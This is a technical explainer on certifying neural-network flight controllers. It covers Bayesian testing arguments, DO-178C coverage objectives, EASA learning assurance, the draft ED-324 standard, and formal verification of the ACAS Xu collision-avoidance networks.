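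9 × e^((p − ε)n) = 19

n = ln(19/9) ÷ (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

The 3/n rule would require 275 million miles. With a prior confidence of only 10%, the conservative method requires 476 million, so it does not always reduce the testing needed. The method also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, that accidents are independent, that neither the car nor its surroundings change, and that the company has good grounds for its 90% confidence.

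The reduction in flying hours is too small for the strictest aviation target. For a ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a goal of 10⁻¹¹ and 90% prior confidence, the same calculation gives about 755 million failure-free hours, or 86,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. The result depends almost entirely on the prior. With 95% prior confidence, the calculation requires no flying at all, because the company already believes what it set out to show.

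That prior could come from a good history of earlier projects. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion of a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But "success" here means that each earlier system actually met the 10⁻⁹ target, which nobody can measure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, because engineers can verify it by established methods.

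Choosing a prior for mathematical convenience can hide how much it contributes to the conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many failure-free demands would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be failure-free. With a standard prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, the answer is 4,602. When they keep only a few features of that prior and assume the worst about the rest, it rises to 46,861, about 42,000 more.

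Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) that software can be certified before there is enough confidence in it to cover the fleet's whole lifetime. If assessors are 99% confident that the software contains no dangerous fault, the chance of no dangerous software failure is at least 99%, however many flights follow. To address the remaining 1%, perhaps a thousand test flights give evidence that even a faulty system would be unlikely to fail dangerously in the first six months, while the fleet is small. Six months of failure-free flying then support the next six months with a larger fleet.

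This proposal fits the way airliners enter service, but Rushby and colleagues had not yet tested whether the numbers work or whether certifiers accept the reasoning. Part of the evidence would also come from early flights with passengers aboard. It would be hard to defend 99% confidence that a neural network contains no dangerous fault, because its weights don't correspond to written requirements.

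### Test flights that differ from service

All these calculations assume that the test flights resemble later use. Suppose the target-following controller fails on one in ten sorties over steep ridges and never fails elsewhere. If only one test sortie in 100 crosses a ridge, the company has a 90% chance of flying 100 sorties without a failure. A customer in the hills, who crosses ridges on half of all sorties, would see failures on 5% of them all, well above the 3% limit calculated from the tests.

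*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the conservative method to this problem. In its example, a self-driving car has a clean record in winter and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe. The numbers are illustrative, not fleet data. The method also needs grounds for believing that the new conditions are no worse, which a company moving from plains to hills would not have.

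### Failures that come in clusters

Sorties on the same day have the same weather, and often the same route and crew. If the weather determines whether the controller fails, and the company flew its 100 sorties on five days, it has tested only five samples of weather. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of days whose weather would cause a failure is then 45%.

One remedy is to allow for dependence between tests in the model, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) does. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that under such a model, more failure-free tests can reduce a cautious assessor's confidence when the prior evidence is weak. Good software would produce a long series of failure-free tests, but so would mediocre software whose successes came in long streaks.

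The problem is worse for assessors who count individual decisions, since a controller makes many each second from nearly identical inputs. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) accept that independence is only approximate for such decisions. Their main concern is logs that record a failure without its type. A car's safety monitor can brake when it need not, or fail to brake when it should. The first error mostly reduces reliability and the second reduces safety, but a coarse log counts them together. Salako and Muhammad find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

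### Software that changes between flights

After a software update, failure-free hours flown on the old version may no longer count. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. A programmer who repairs one function can at least argue that the rest of the program is unchanged, but retraining a neural network may alter every weight, leaving no unchanged part to rely on.

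Zhao and colleagues put numbers on this. Version A of their car has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. The clean miles that version B needs for the same claim depend on how confident the company is that B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse | Further clean miles for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

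At 80% confidence, the new version, B, needs more than twice as much testing as the old version, A, did, even with A's record to draw on. This is because the company had a direct basis for being 90% sure that A met its goal, but for B it has only a comparison with A. Extending A's record eventually makes the problem worse, because the better A looks, the more of the remaining doubt is about whether B is as good.

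Frequent updates can therefore stop the evidence from accumulating. A fleet that flies 1,000 hours a month and receives a retrained controller every month never has more than 1,000 hours on one version. Unless the developer can justify counting hours from earlier versions, the lowest upper limit on the failure rate that the fleet can show is one failure in about 333 hours. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so their method does not cover a company that retrains its controller and moves it to new terrain at the same time.

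Adaptive software changes as it flies, so the failure-free hours of even a single flight come from a series of slightly different controllers. The company could count whole flights instead, but only if each flight starts from the same settings, which it won't if the software keeps what it learned on the last one.

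## Evidence from the development record

No practical amount of flying can show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators therefore approve flight-control software based mostly on a record of how its developers specified, wrote and checked it. Software fails only because of mistakes in its design, so if the record shows that developers searched hard for mistakes, few should remain.

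### How DO-178C works

The main standard for this record is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote together and finished in 2011. An applicant may propose another method, but both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept this one. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) calls it the classic example of a standard that lets one set of evidence satisfy both regulators.

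The software's design assurance level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. An objective is something the developer has to demonstrate, such as that the code complies with its requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the author has to check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code that the tests must exercise |
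|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

DO-178C does not allow a software level to be used as a failure rate in the aircraft's safety calculations, so meeting all 71 objectives does not amount to a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

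Most of the objectives concern the path from requirements to code to tests. Suppose the target-following aircraft has an aircraft-level requirement to stay at least 1,000 ft above the ground, and hand-written software to meet it. Engineers turn this into a high-level software requirement, such as "command a climb if the predicted height in the next 20 seconds is below 1,000 ft". They then write low-level requirements that specify the inputs, arithmetic and timing, and a programmer writes code to match. At each step they record which earlier requirement the new requirement or code is meant to meet.

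Testers write tests from the requirements and include abnormal inputs, such as a missing or absurd terrain height. An inspector can then pick any line of code and ask which requirement it serves and which test checks it.

### Measuring what the tests exercised

After running the tests, engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests exercised. At Level A they use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

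The A320's ground-spoiler logic makes a convenient example. In simplified form, the spoilers rise if

(left gear compressed AND right gear compressed) OR wheels spinning

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Left gear compressed | Right gear compressed | Wheels spinning | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Rise |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay down |
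| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay down |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Rise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left gear, and their outcomes differ. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for the right gear, and of tests 2 and 4 for the wheels. In general, a decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests compared with 1,024.

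The weaker measures can miss mistakes. Test 1 alone runs the statement that raises the spoilers, and tests 1 and 2 together make the decision come out both true and false, which is enough for Level B. If the programmer forgot the right gear and wrote "left gear compressed OR wheels spinning", tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but test 3 would fail because the spoilers would rise with only the left gear compressed.

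But test 2 is close to what happened at Warsaw, where the aircraft touched down on its right gear and the wheels did not spin up. The table's expected result is that the spoilers stay down, so the software passes. Because the expected results come from the requirements, the tests can achieve full MC/DC and still confirm the behaviour that helped put the aircraft off the runway.

Coverage is better at exposing code that no requirement calls for. Suppose the company reuses an autopilot from a survey aircraft, and the program still contains a routine that descends to 200 ft when the battery is low. No requirement for the new aircraft mentions this, so no test written from its requirements runs the routine, and the coverage tool reports the lines as unexecuted. The engineers then have to find out whether they missed a test, missed a requirement, or kept unneeded code. If the code is unneeded,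 they remove it or show that nothing can activate it. This gives conventional software a practical but imperfect check for unwanted functions, because lines that do run during the tests can also have unwanted effects.

### Why a neural network defeats the method

Suppose the company adds a small neural network that estimates the distance to the vehicle from ten measurements, such as the vehicle's size and position in the camera picture. The network has two layers of 64 neurons, the units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result, and one output. It has 4,929 adjustable numbers:

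(10 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 1 + 1) = 4,929

The program that runs a neural network can be a few short loops that multiply, add and replace negative results with zero. Any input sends the computer through all the loops, and in a network with 128 neurons a single input will usually produce both positive and negative results. One test can therefore exercise every statement and every decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues also say that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a neural network.

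Replacing all 4,929 of the network's parameters with random numbers would make the network useless, because its behaviour depends on their values. Structural coverage would still be 100%, because it only measures whether the tests execute the code's loops.

Tracing fails as well, because the weights don't correspond to any written requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a standard for machine learning, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In a presentation on it, they say that the machine develops the low-level design itself and that nobody can trace that design directly to a functional need.

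*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) introduced neuron coverage as an alternative to code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. In the paper's experiments, ten randomly chosen inputs covered all the code of every network but at most about a third of the neurons, so neuron coverage can distinguish a thin set of tests from a varied one when code coverage cannot. The paper's tool searched for inputs that activated new neurons and caused similar networks to give different outputs. It found thousands of wrong outputs, including dangerous steering by driving networks. This is good evidence for the search as a whole but weaker evidence for neuron coverage, because the differences between the networks' outputs revealed the errors.

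Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the measure more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified existing methods of generating difficult inputs to also raise neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and led the networks to give a narrower range of answers. Neither team tested a flight controller, but neuron coverage is a poor basis for approval because it can rise while the tests get worse.

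Even if neuron coverage tracked test quality well, its gaps would also be hard to interpret. When tests leave a line of ordinary code unexecuted, engineers can read it and ask why it was written, but an inactive neuron has no documented purpose to check. Dangerous behavior may also depend on a combination of neurons that the tests activated only separately. A set of 128 neurons that are each on or off has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

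### Learning assurance

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the process of learning from data. It must also show that the trained model meets its requirements and handles inputs that were not in its training data. The focus of the evidence shifts to the data and training because, as EASA (2026) explained to Asian and Pacific regulators, a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

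Engineers traditionally draw development as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of larger and larger assemblies. EASA extends this to a W. Developers work down from requirements to data and training, then up to the middle peak, where they verify the trained model before it runs on the aircraft's computer. They then work down again to install the model, and up through the usual integration tests.

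In learning assurance, data serve much of the purpose that low-level requirements serve in DO-178C. Developers have to state their requirements for the data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and then check that the data meet them. They also have to keep enough records to trace a finished model back to the data and training run that produced it.

The hardest thing to check is whether the data cover the operating domain. Suppose the distance estimator has to work across six variables, including ground slope, light and vehicle speed. If the company divides each variable into ten bands, there are a million combinations. Ten million examples would average ten per combination, but many combinations would have none because flights spend most of their time in ordinary conditions. The company could settle for covering every pair of bands from different variables, of which there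 are only 1,500. It could then have examples of steep ground in low light and of fast vehicles on steep ground, but none of a fast vehicle on steep ground in low light.

Dividing the operating domain into variables and bands requires judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper, offers a procedure for this that follows EASA's guidance. The paper applies its framework to pyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data, and defines a more detailed operating domain than others had for the same use. The added detail helps testers see gaps, but it does not show that the right variables were chosen.

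A model generalises if it works on inputs that were not in its training data. EASA's objectives call for numerical bounds on how well a model generalises. The direct way to get a bound is to test the model on data held back from training. Suppose the company allows errors of more than 25 m on fewer than 1% of inputs, and the estimator makes 60 such errors on 10,000 held-back examples. The observed rate is 0.6% and the 95% upper limit is about 0.74%, so the estimator passes.

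That calculation assumes that the 10,000 examples are independent and resemble the data the model will receive in service. Successive frames from one flight are not independent. The company also has to keep the test data out of every decision about the model. If engineers try 50 versions and keep the one with the best test score, some of that score is luck.

Theory offers another kind of bound, which needs no held-back data. If a developer picks a model from k possible ones and trains it on n independent examples, then with 95% confidence

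true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln k + ln 20) ÷ 2n]

Each of the 4,929 numbers in the estimator might take 32 bits of computer memory, so the number of possible networks, k, is 2¹⁵⁷⁷²⁸, and ln k is about 109,000. With a million examples, the extra term is about 0.23. The bound therefore allows a network that made no errors in training to be wrong about 23% of the time in service. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 547 million examples. More refined bounds exist, but this textbook calculation shows why a developer would rather rely on held-back data. EASA supported a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical methods.

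**Stability.** The output should not change much when the input changes slightly. If the measured size of the vehicle in the picture changes by 1%, the estimated distance should not jump from 400 m to 600 m. A developer can write this as a limit L:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|

Here f is the network, x and x′ are two nearby inputs, and |x − x′| is the distance between them. Testers can look for pairs that break the limit, but finding none does not prove that none exist. A mathematical proof can sometimes establish whether the limit holds for a whole range of inputs.

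This kind of stability is a property of the network alone. A controller whose commands change smoothly with its inputs can still make the aircraft oscillate if each command arrives half a second late, so developers need separate evidence about the stability of the closed loop.

Developers train networks on powerful computers, then install them on smaller ones for flight. They may round the weights to save memory or rewrite the program in another language. EASA's objectives require them to document any such change and show that it does not make the network's behaviour worse. The draft standard requires this check after the software and hardware are integrated, because checking them separately would not show whether the installed network still matches the trained one.

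EASA also wants explanations of the model's behaviour for both the engineers who check it and the people who use it. Where the model's inner workings can't be examined well enough, EASA expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

### A neural network that recommends an altitude

Collins Aerospace took a learned component, its Recommended Cruise Level function, through part of this process with the FAA. The function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilots, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing. Collins and the FAA chose this function because the pilots decide whether to follow its advice, which makes it Level D.

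Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and intended use, including its operating domain. The paper also covered where the training data came from, how Collins prepared the data and trained the network, and how accurate and reliable the network was in tests. Collins and the FAA then worked out how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. They recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle questions that its rules do not address. The FAA approved the issue paper, which applies to several of the agency's equipment standards. Although the network is only a small part of a larger system, the FAA did not relax its requirements for it.

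Cofer, who co-wrote the published account with two others, works for Collins, so the account is partly the applicant's own description. In the issue paper, the FAA approved a method of showing compliance, which is a step short of approving equipment for sale. Even so, it is one of the few such agreements about an actual network.

This case is easier than a flight controller's in two ways. At Level D, DO-178C requires no structural coverage and drops the objectives for low-level requirements, so Collins did not have to solve the problems that neural networks cause in those areas. The function also had a conventional algorithm behind it, and if engineers can run that algorithm on the ground, they can compute the right answer for as many inputs as they like. The company with the target-following aircraft has no algorithm that gives the right control command at every moment, which is presumably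 why it trained a controller.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), from a research project for the FAA, examines a much more dangerous function. Its hypothetical system lines an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown. Neural networks use images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The flight management system and autopilot then steer. The paper considers one scenario in which a human can override them and another with no human.

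Paul and colleagues built their arguments around the Overarching Properties and assumed Level A to test them hard. They looked for failures in the whole system, in the part that interprets the pictures and in the network itself, and then wrote requirements to limit the damage. One requirement applies to the flight management system, which receives the network's output. That seems sensible, since the flight management system is conventional software that engineers can check by conventional means. Using three cameras also protects against a dirty lens, but it helps much less if none of the networks' training pictures showed, say, a snow-covered runway.

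The project shows how a Level A argument might be organised. It covers only networks trained by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. Paul and colleagues say the approach needs further work before it is robust and practical.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

No industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is finished yet. The closest is a draft that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls ARP6983. In August 2025, its drafters were aiming to finish it in June 2026 and were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

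The first issue of the standard will cover air traffic control and both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only up to Level C. The committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B, so a developer cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment requires either level. EASA has taken a similar position, initially accepting no learned components at Levels A or B.

EASA is also writing rules. In November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA took comments for three months and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its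 responses to the comments or the second proposal.

EASA's technical guidance is ahead of its rules. The third issue of its concept paper on AI, released for comment on 3 June 2026, extends to advanced automation, where the human may be elsewhere or absent (EASA, 2026). Earlier issues dealt with AI that has a person in charge or alongside, so this is the first to cover the kind of flying an uncrewed aircraft does by itself.

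In the United States, the FAA published the research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* in June 2026, but it describes work from September 2021 to September 2024. The project reviewed methods of checking AI for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance, along with run-time monitors and plans for handling failures. The report recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. It does not create a new way to get a product approved.

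These documents treat software trained by reinforcement learning, and software that adapts in flight, as follows:

| Document | Reinforcement learning | Adaptive software |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Left to a second issue; a study of the gaps is due in June 2027 | Excluded |
| NPA 2025-07 | Excluded for now; EASA plans to add it | Not among the announced topics, current or future |
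| EASA concept paper, proposed third issue | Included | Not among the announced additions |
| FAA research report of June 2026 | No separate recommendation in the abstract | No separate recommendation in the abstract |

The NPA entries come from Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, which lists supervised and unsupervised learning as the current scope. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data.

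Guidance written for a fixed set of data is poorly suited to reinforcement learning. People can count, inspect and correct the examples a supervised network learns from, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning produces its own examples by acting in a simulator, and they change as it improves. For example, once it learns to avoid steep ridges, it stops collecting experience of them. It also learns from rewards, so there are no labels to check, and a perfectly recorded reward can still favour flying too low. An equivalent to the data check would cover the simulator, the reward and the range of situations the controller visited.

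Adaptive software is further from certification because the W-shaped development process ends when a verified model is installed, and adaptive software keeps changing after that. The FAA studied how it might certify such systems as early as 2016, but none of the new documents describes a way to do it.

The company with the target-following aircraft would therefore have to negotiate its own terms with regulators, even if its controller needed only Level D. In the United States it would need an issue paper like the one Collins obtained, and in Europe it would need special conditions based on EASA's guidance. This lets a project go ahead before the standard exists, but another applicant can't be sure of getting the same terms.

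### Does following the process make software safer?

Critics of process standards object that nobody has shown how much the required activities reduce failures. Their objection is hard to refute, because measuring the difference between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would require impossibly long tests, the same problem that led regulators to rely on the process.

The direct evidence is thin and mixed. In *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ described examining software that suppliers had developed to DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. His analysts still found errors, some relevant to safety, and saw no clear difference between Level A and Level B software. Level A differs from Level B mainly in requiring MC/DC and more independent checks, so if these removed many errors, the Level A code should have contained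 fewer. However, the comparison was not an experiment, and the Level A programs may have been harder to write. Errors left in the code also do not necessarily cause failures in flight.

*An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) provides some support for MC/DC, though from only one program, the software that controlled a satellite's orientation. Tests added to achieve MC/DC found important errors that functional testing had missed and that a weaker coverage measure would also have missed. Achieving MC/DC took about 40% of the total testing time.

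Defenders of the standards point out that airliners have relied on certified software for decades, and they usually claim that no fatal airliner crash has been traced to code that departed from its requirements. If airliners fly roughly 50 million hours a year, 20 years without such a crash would be a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on such crashes would then be about three per billion flight hours for all the onboard software combined, a limit that no test programme could establish.

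The record is strong evidence that the whole arrangement works, including backup computers, trained pilots, cautious designers and close questioning by regulators. It doesn't show how much MC/DC or any other single objective contributed. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini's argument about fault-free software could explain how such objectives improve safety, if thorough checking often leaves no dangerous faults. The record also provides little evidence about mistakes in the requirements, such as the one at Warsaw.

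This record provides little evidence about learned software. The good results come from programs that people wrote, read and traced, and learning assurance replaces those steps with others that have almost no service history. Limiting learned software to Level C and below is reasonable because it lets regulators gain some experience where failures do less harm. But that experience will accumulate slowly, and a good record for software that gives altitude advice would be weak evidence about a network that moves the elevators.

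According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a similar concern that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the model that will fly. It wants applicants to set requirements for each system and show that the deployed system meets them. These requirements would cover precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to small input changes and completeness of data.

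This would give a tester something to measure, unlike a record of well-run meetings and reviews. But most of these are properties of single outputs. A network that commands the elevators can be accurate on 99.9% of inputs and still crash the aircraft if its errors come one after another during a climb over a ridge.

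## Mathematical proof about neural-network controllers

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, whereas testing a network on 10,000 inputs does not guarantee how it will behave on any other input. A proof therefore suits the 1,000 ft floor better than the 95% tracking requirement, which depends on how often each situation comes up.

The program that searches for such a proof is a verifier. Its user supplies a trained network f, a set of inputs and a property that the output should have. The verifier then tries to establish that

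for every input x in the set, f(x) has the property

For the distance estimator, the set might be all measurements within 1% of one recorded example, and the property might be that the estimate stays between 380 m and 420 m. The search can end with a proof or with a counterexample, which is an input from the set whose output violates the property. It can also run out of time, which is not evidence for or against the property.

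### A network with two units

Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation calculates the range of each unit separately. The first unit gives 0 to 2 and the second gives 0 to 1, so y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but the upper bound is too high to prove the property because it combines the first unit's output at x = 2 with the second unit's output at x = 1 or below, and x cannot have both values at once.

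The second unit switches on at x = 1, so the verifier can split the problem there. Below 1, the second unit outputs zero and y = x, which runs from 0 to 1. Above 1, both units are on, and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range is therefore 0 to 1, and the property holds.

This works because the verifier keeps the formula for each unit, so the two x's cancel. If it kept only ranges, it would still get 0 to 2 for the upper half. It could use ranges alone if it cut the input into narrower pieces, since a piece of width w in the upper half gives 1 − w to 1 + w. Proving that y never exceeds 1.01 would then take 100 pieces. That takes little computation for one input, but 100 pieces for each of five inputs makes ten billion combinations.

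Splitting on the units is exact, but the number of possible cases doubles with every unit, reaching about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers can still work because many units never switch within the chosen set of inputs, and those units need no split. In the example, the first unit is always on because x is never negative, so one split is enough.

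### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case for verifiers comes from collision avoidance. Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft on a collision course. Engineers designing its intended successors, the ACAS X family, model encounters using probabilities and have a computer work out the best advice for each situation. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, advises the aircraft to turn left or right.

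The computed advice fills a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 MB, to approximate the table. These networks were an early experiment, so their faults are not evidence of faults in the table.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which of the 45 networks runs. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn of 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3° per second. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

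Katz and colleagues built a verifier, also called Reluplex, that puts off splitting for as long as it can. It lets a unit's input and output disagree for a while, repairs the disagreements one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41; out of time on 4 |
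| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
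| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was weak left, the network advises weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The property was stricter than people wanted. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown it, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

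The time a proof takes depends heavily on the size of the input set. In one situation, Katz and colleagues needed six seconds to prove that changing the inputs by up to 0.01, in the network's own units, could not change the advice. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. A stability limit that holds for every pair of nearby inputs is harder to prove, because the verifier has to compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units. Katz and colleagues proved such limits only for small networks.

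### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each of these properties concerns a single output. Suppose a network alternates every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn. It satisfies the property "never advise clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead", but the aircraft weaves around its original heading and flies into the intruder. To rule this out, a proof has to cover the closed loop, which includes a mathematical model of how the aircraft move as well as the network.

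Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the 45 networks. In their model, the aircraft turns at exactly the advised rate as soon as it gets the advice, its sensors are perfect, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Each encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart and counts as a collision if they come within 500 ft of each other at the same height.

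Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collision. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft were closing vertically. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that leads to the collision. They discarded the paths for which the networks would not, then went back another second. The collision is possible if any path reaches the starting distance, and impossible if all paths are discarded before then.

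They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, to keep the number of network runs finite. They started with steps of 500 ft, 100 ft per second and 1.5°. Rounding can change the networks' advice, so they replayed each collision on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they tried again with finer steps.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision with the original networks. In one case, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the two still collided. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path. In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the intruder's direction passed straight behind the aircraft a few seconds before the collision. The angle jumps from −180° to 180° at that point, and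 the advice switched from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran suspect that the jump in the input caused the error.

The second case is the most worrying, because the aircraft would have been safe without the system. Engineers usually judge a collision-avoidance system by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system. One that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one would score very well on that measure.

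Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same constant height. Each batch of 1.5 million contained about 17 collisions, and in every collision the aircraft with the networks was flying slower than 453 ft per second. The backward search found a collision at 882 ft per second. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the highest speed in a collision was 343 ft per second in the random encounters and 964 in the backward search. Someone relying on the random encounters could have wrongly concluded that fast aircraft were safe.

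The networks could pass the single-decision checks and still cause collisions because those checks cover only particular situations, such as an intruder directly ahead, and accept any output that meets the property. A collision can build up over more than a hundred decisions, many of them in situations that no property covers. A network can also break a property without doing anything harmful, as 35 networks did.

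### Proofs about a model of the aircraft

When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft per second, they proved that the version with rounding had no collisions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It is much weaker evidence about a real aircraft than the collisions are, because the model assumes perfect sensors and instant turns. Noise and delay could cause a collision that doesn't occur in the model, but an operator can hardly count on them to prevent one that does.

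The turns are a good example. For an aircraft in level flight,

tan(bank angle) = speed × turn rate ÷ gravity = 1,000 × 0.0524 ÷ 32.2 ≈ 1.63

where the turn rate of 3° per second is written as 0.0524 radians per second. The bank angle is therefore about 58°, roughly twice what an airliner normally uses, and the model reaches the full turn rate instantly. The speeds for which the proof succeeded are those at which this assumption is least realistic.

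The model also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at 1,200 ft per second, would cross the 1,000 ft width of the danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. Their proof applies only to the networks with rounding, so a company relying on it would have to install the rounding on the aircraft too. Bak and Tran think the rounding could appeal to certifiers because it makes the software behave like a large table.

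A proof can allow for less ideal conditions by assuming ranges, such as a turn rate between 2° and 3° per second. An earlier analysis of a simpler collision-avoidance system used a method that can include sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay. That analysis took 227 processor-hours for a single pair of speeds. Bak and Tran's method handled larger networks at the same speeds in about a minute, but it did not allow for those errors and delays.

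A proof that the target-following aircraft stays above its 1,000 ft floor might assume that the aircraft can always climb at 10 ft per second or more. Engineers can check this assumption with flight tests but not with a verifier. If a heavily loaded aircraft on a hot day can climb at only 7 ft per second, it may sink below the floor even though the proof about the model is correct.

### Certificates that a network has learned

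Following every path through an encounter becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Engineers can sometimes avoid it with a barrier function, which gives each state of the aircraft a number B. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, set out the conditions:

- B is zero or more in every state where a flight can start.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
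- Wherever B is zero or more, the controller and the aircraft's motion together keep it from falling below zero.

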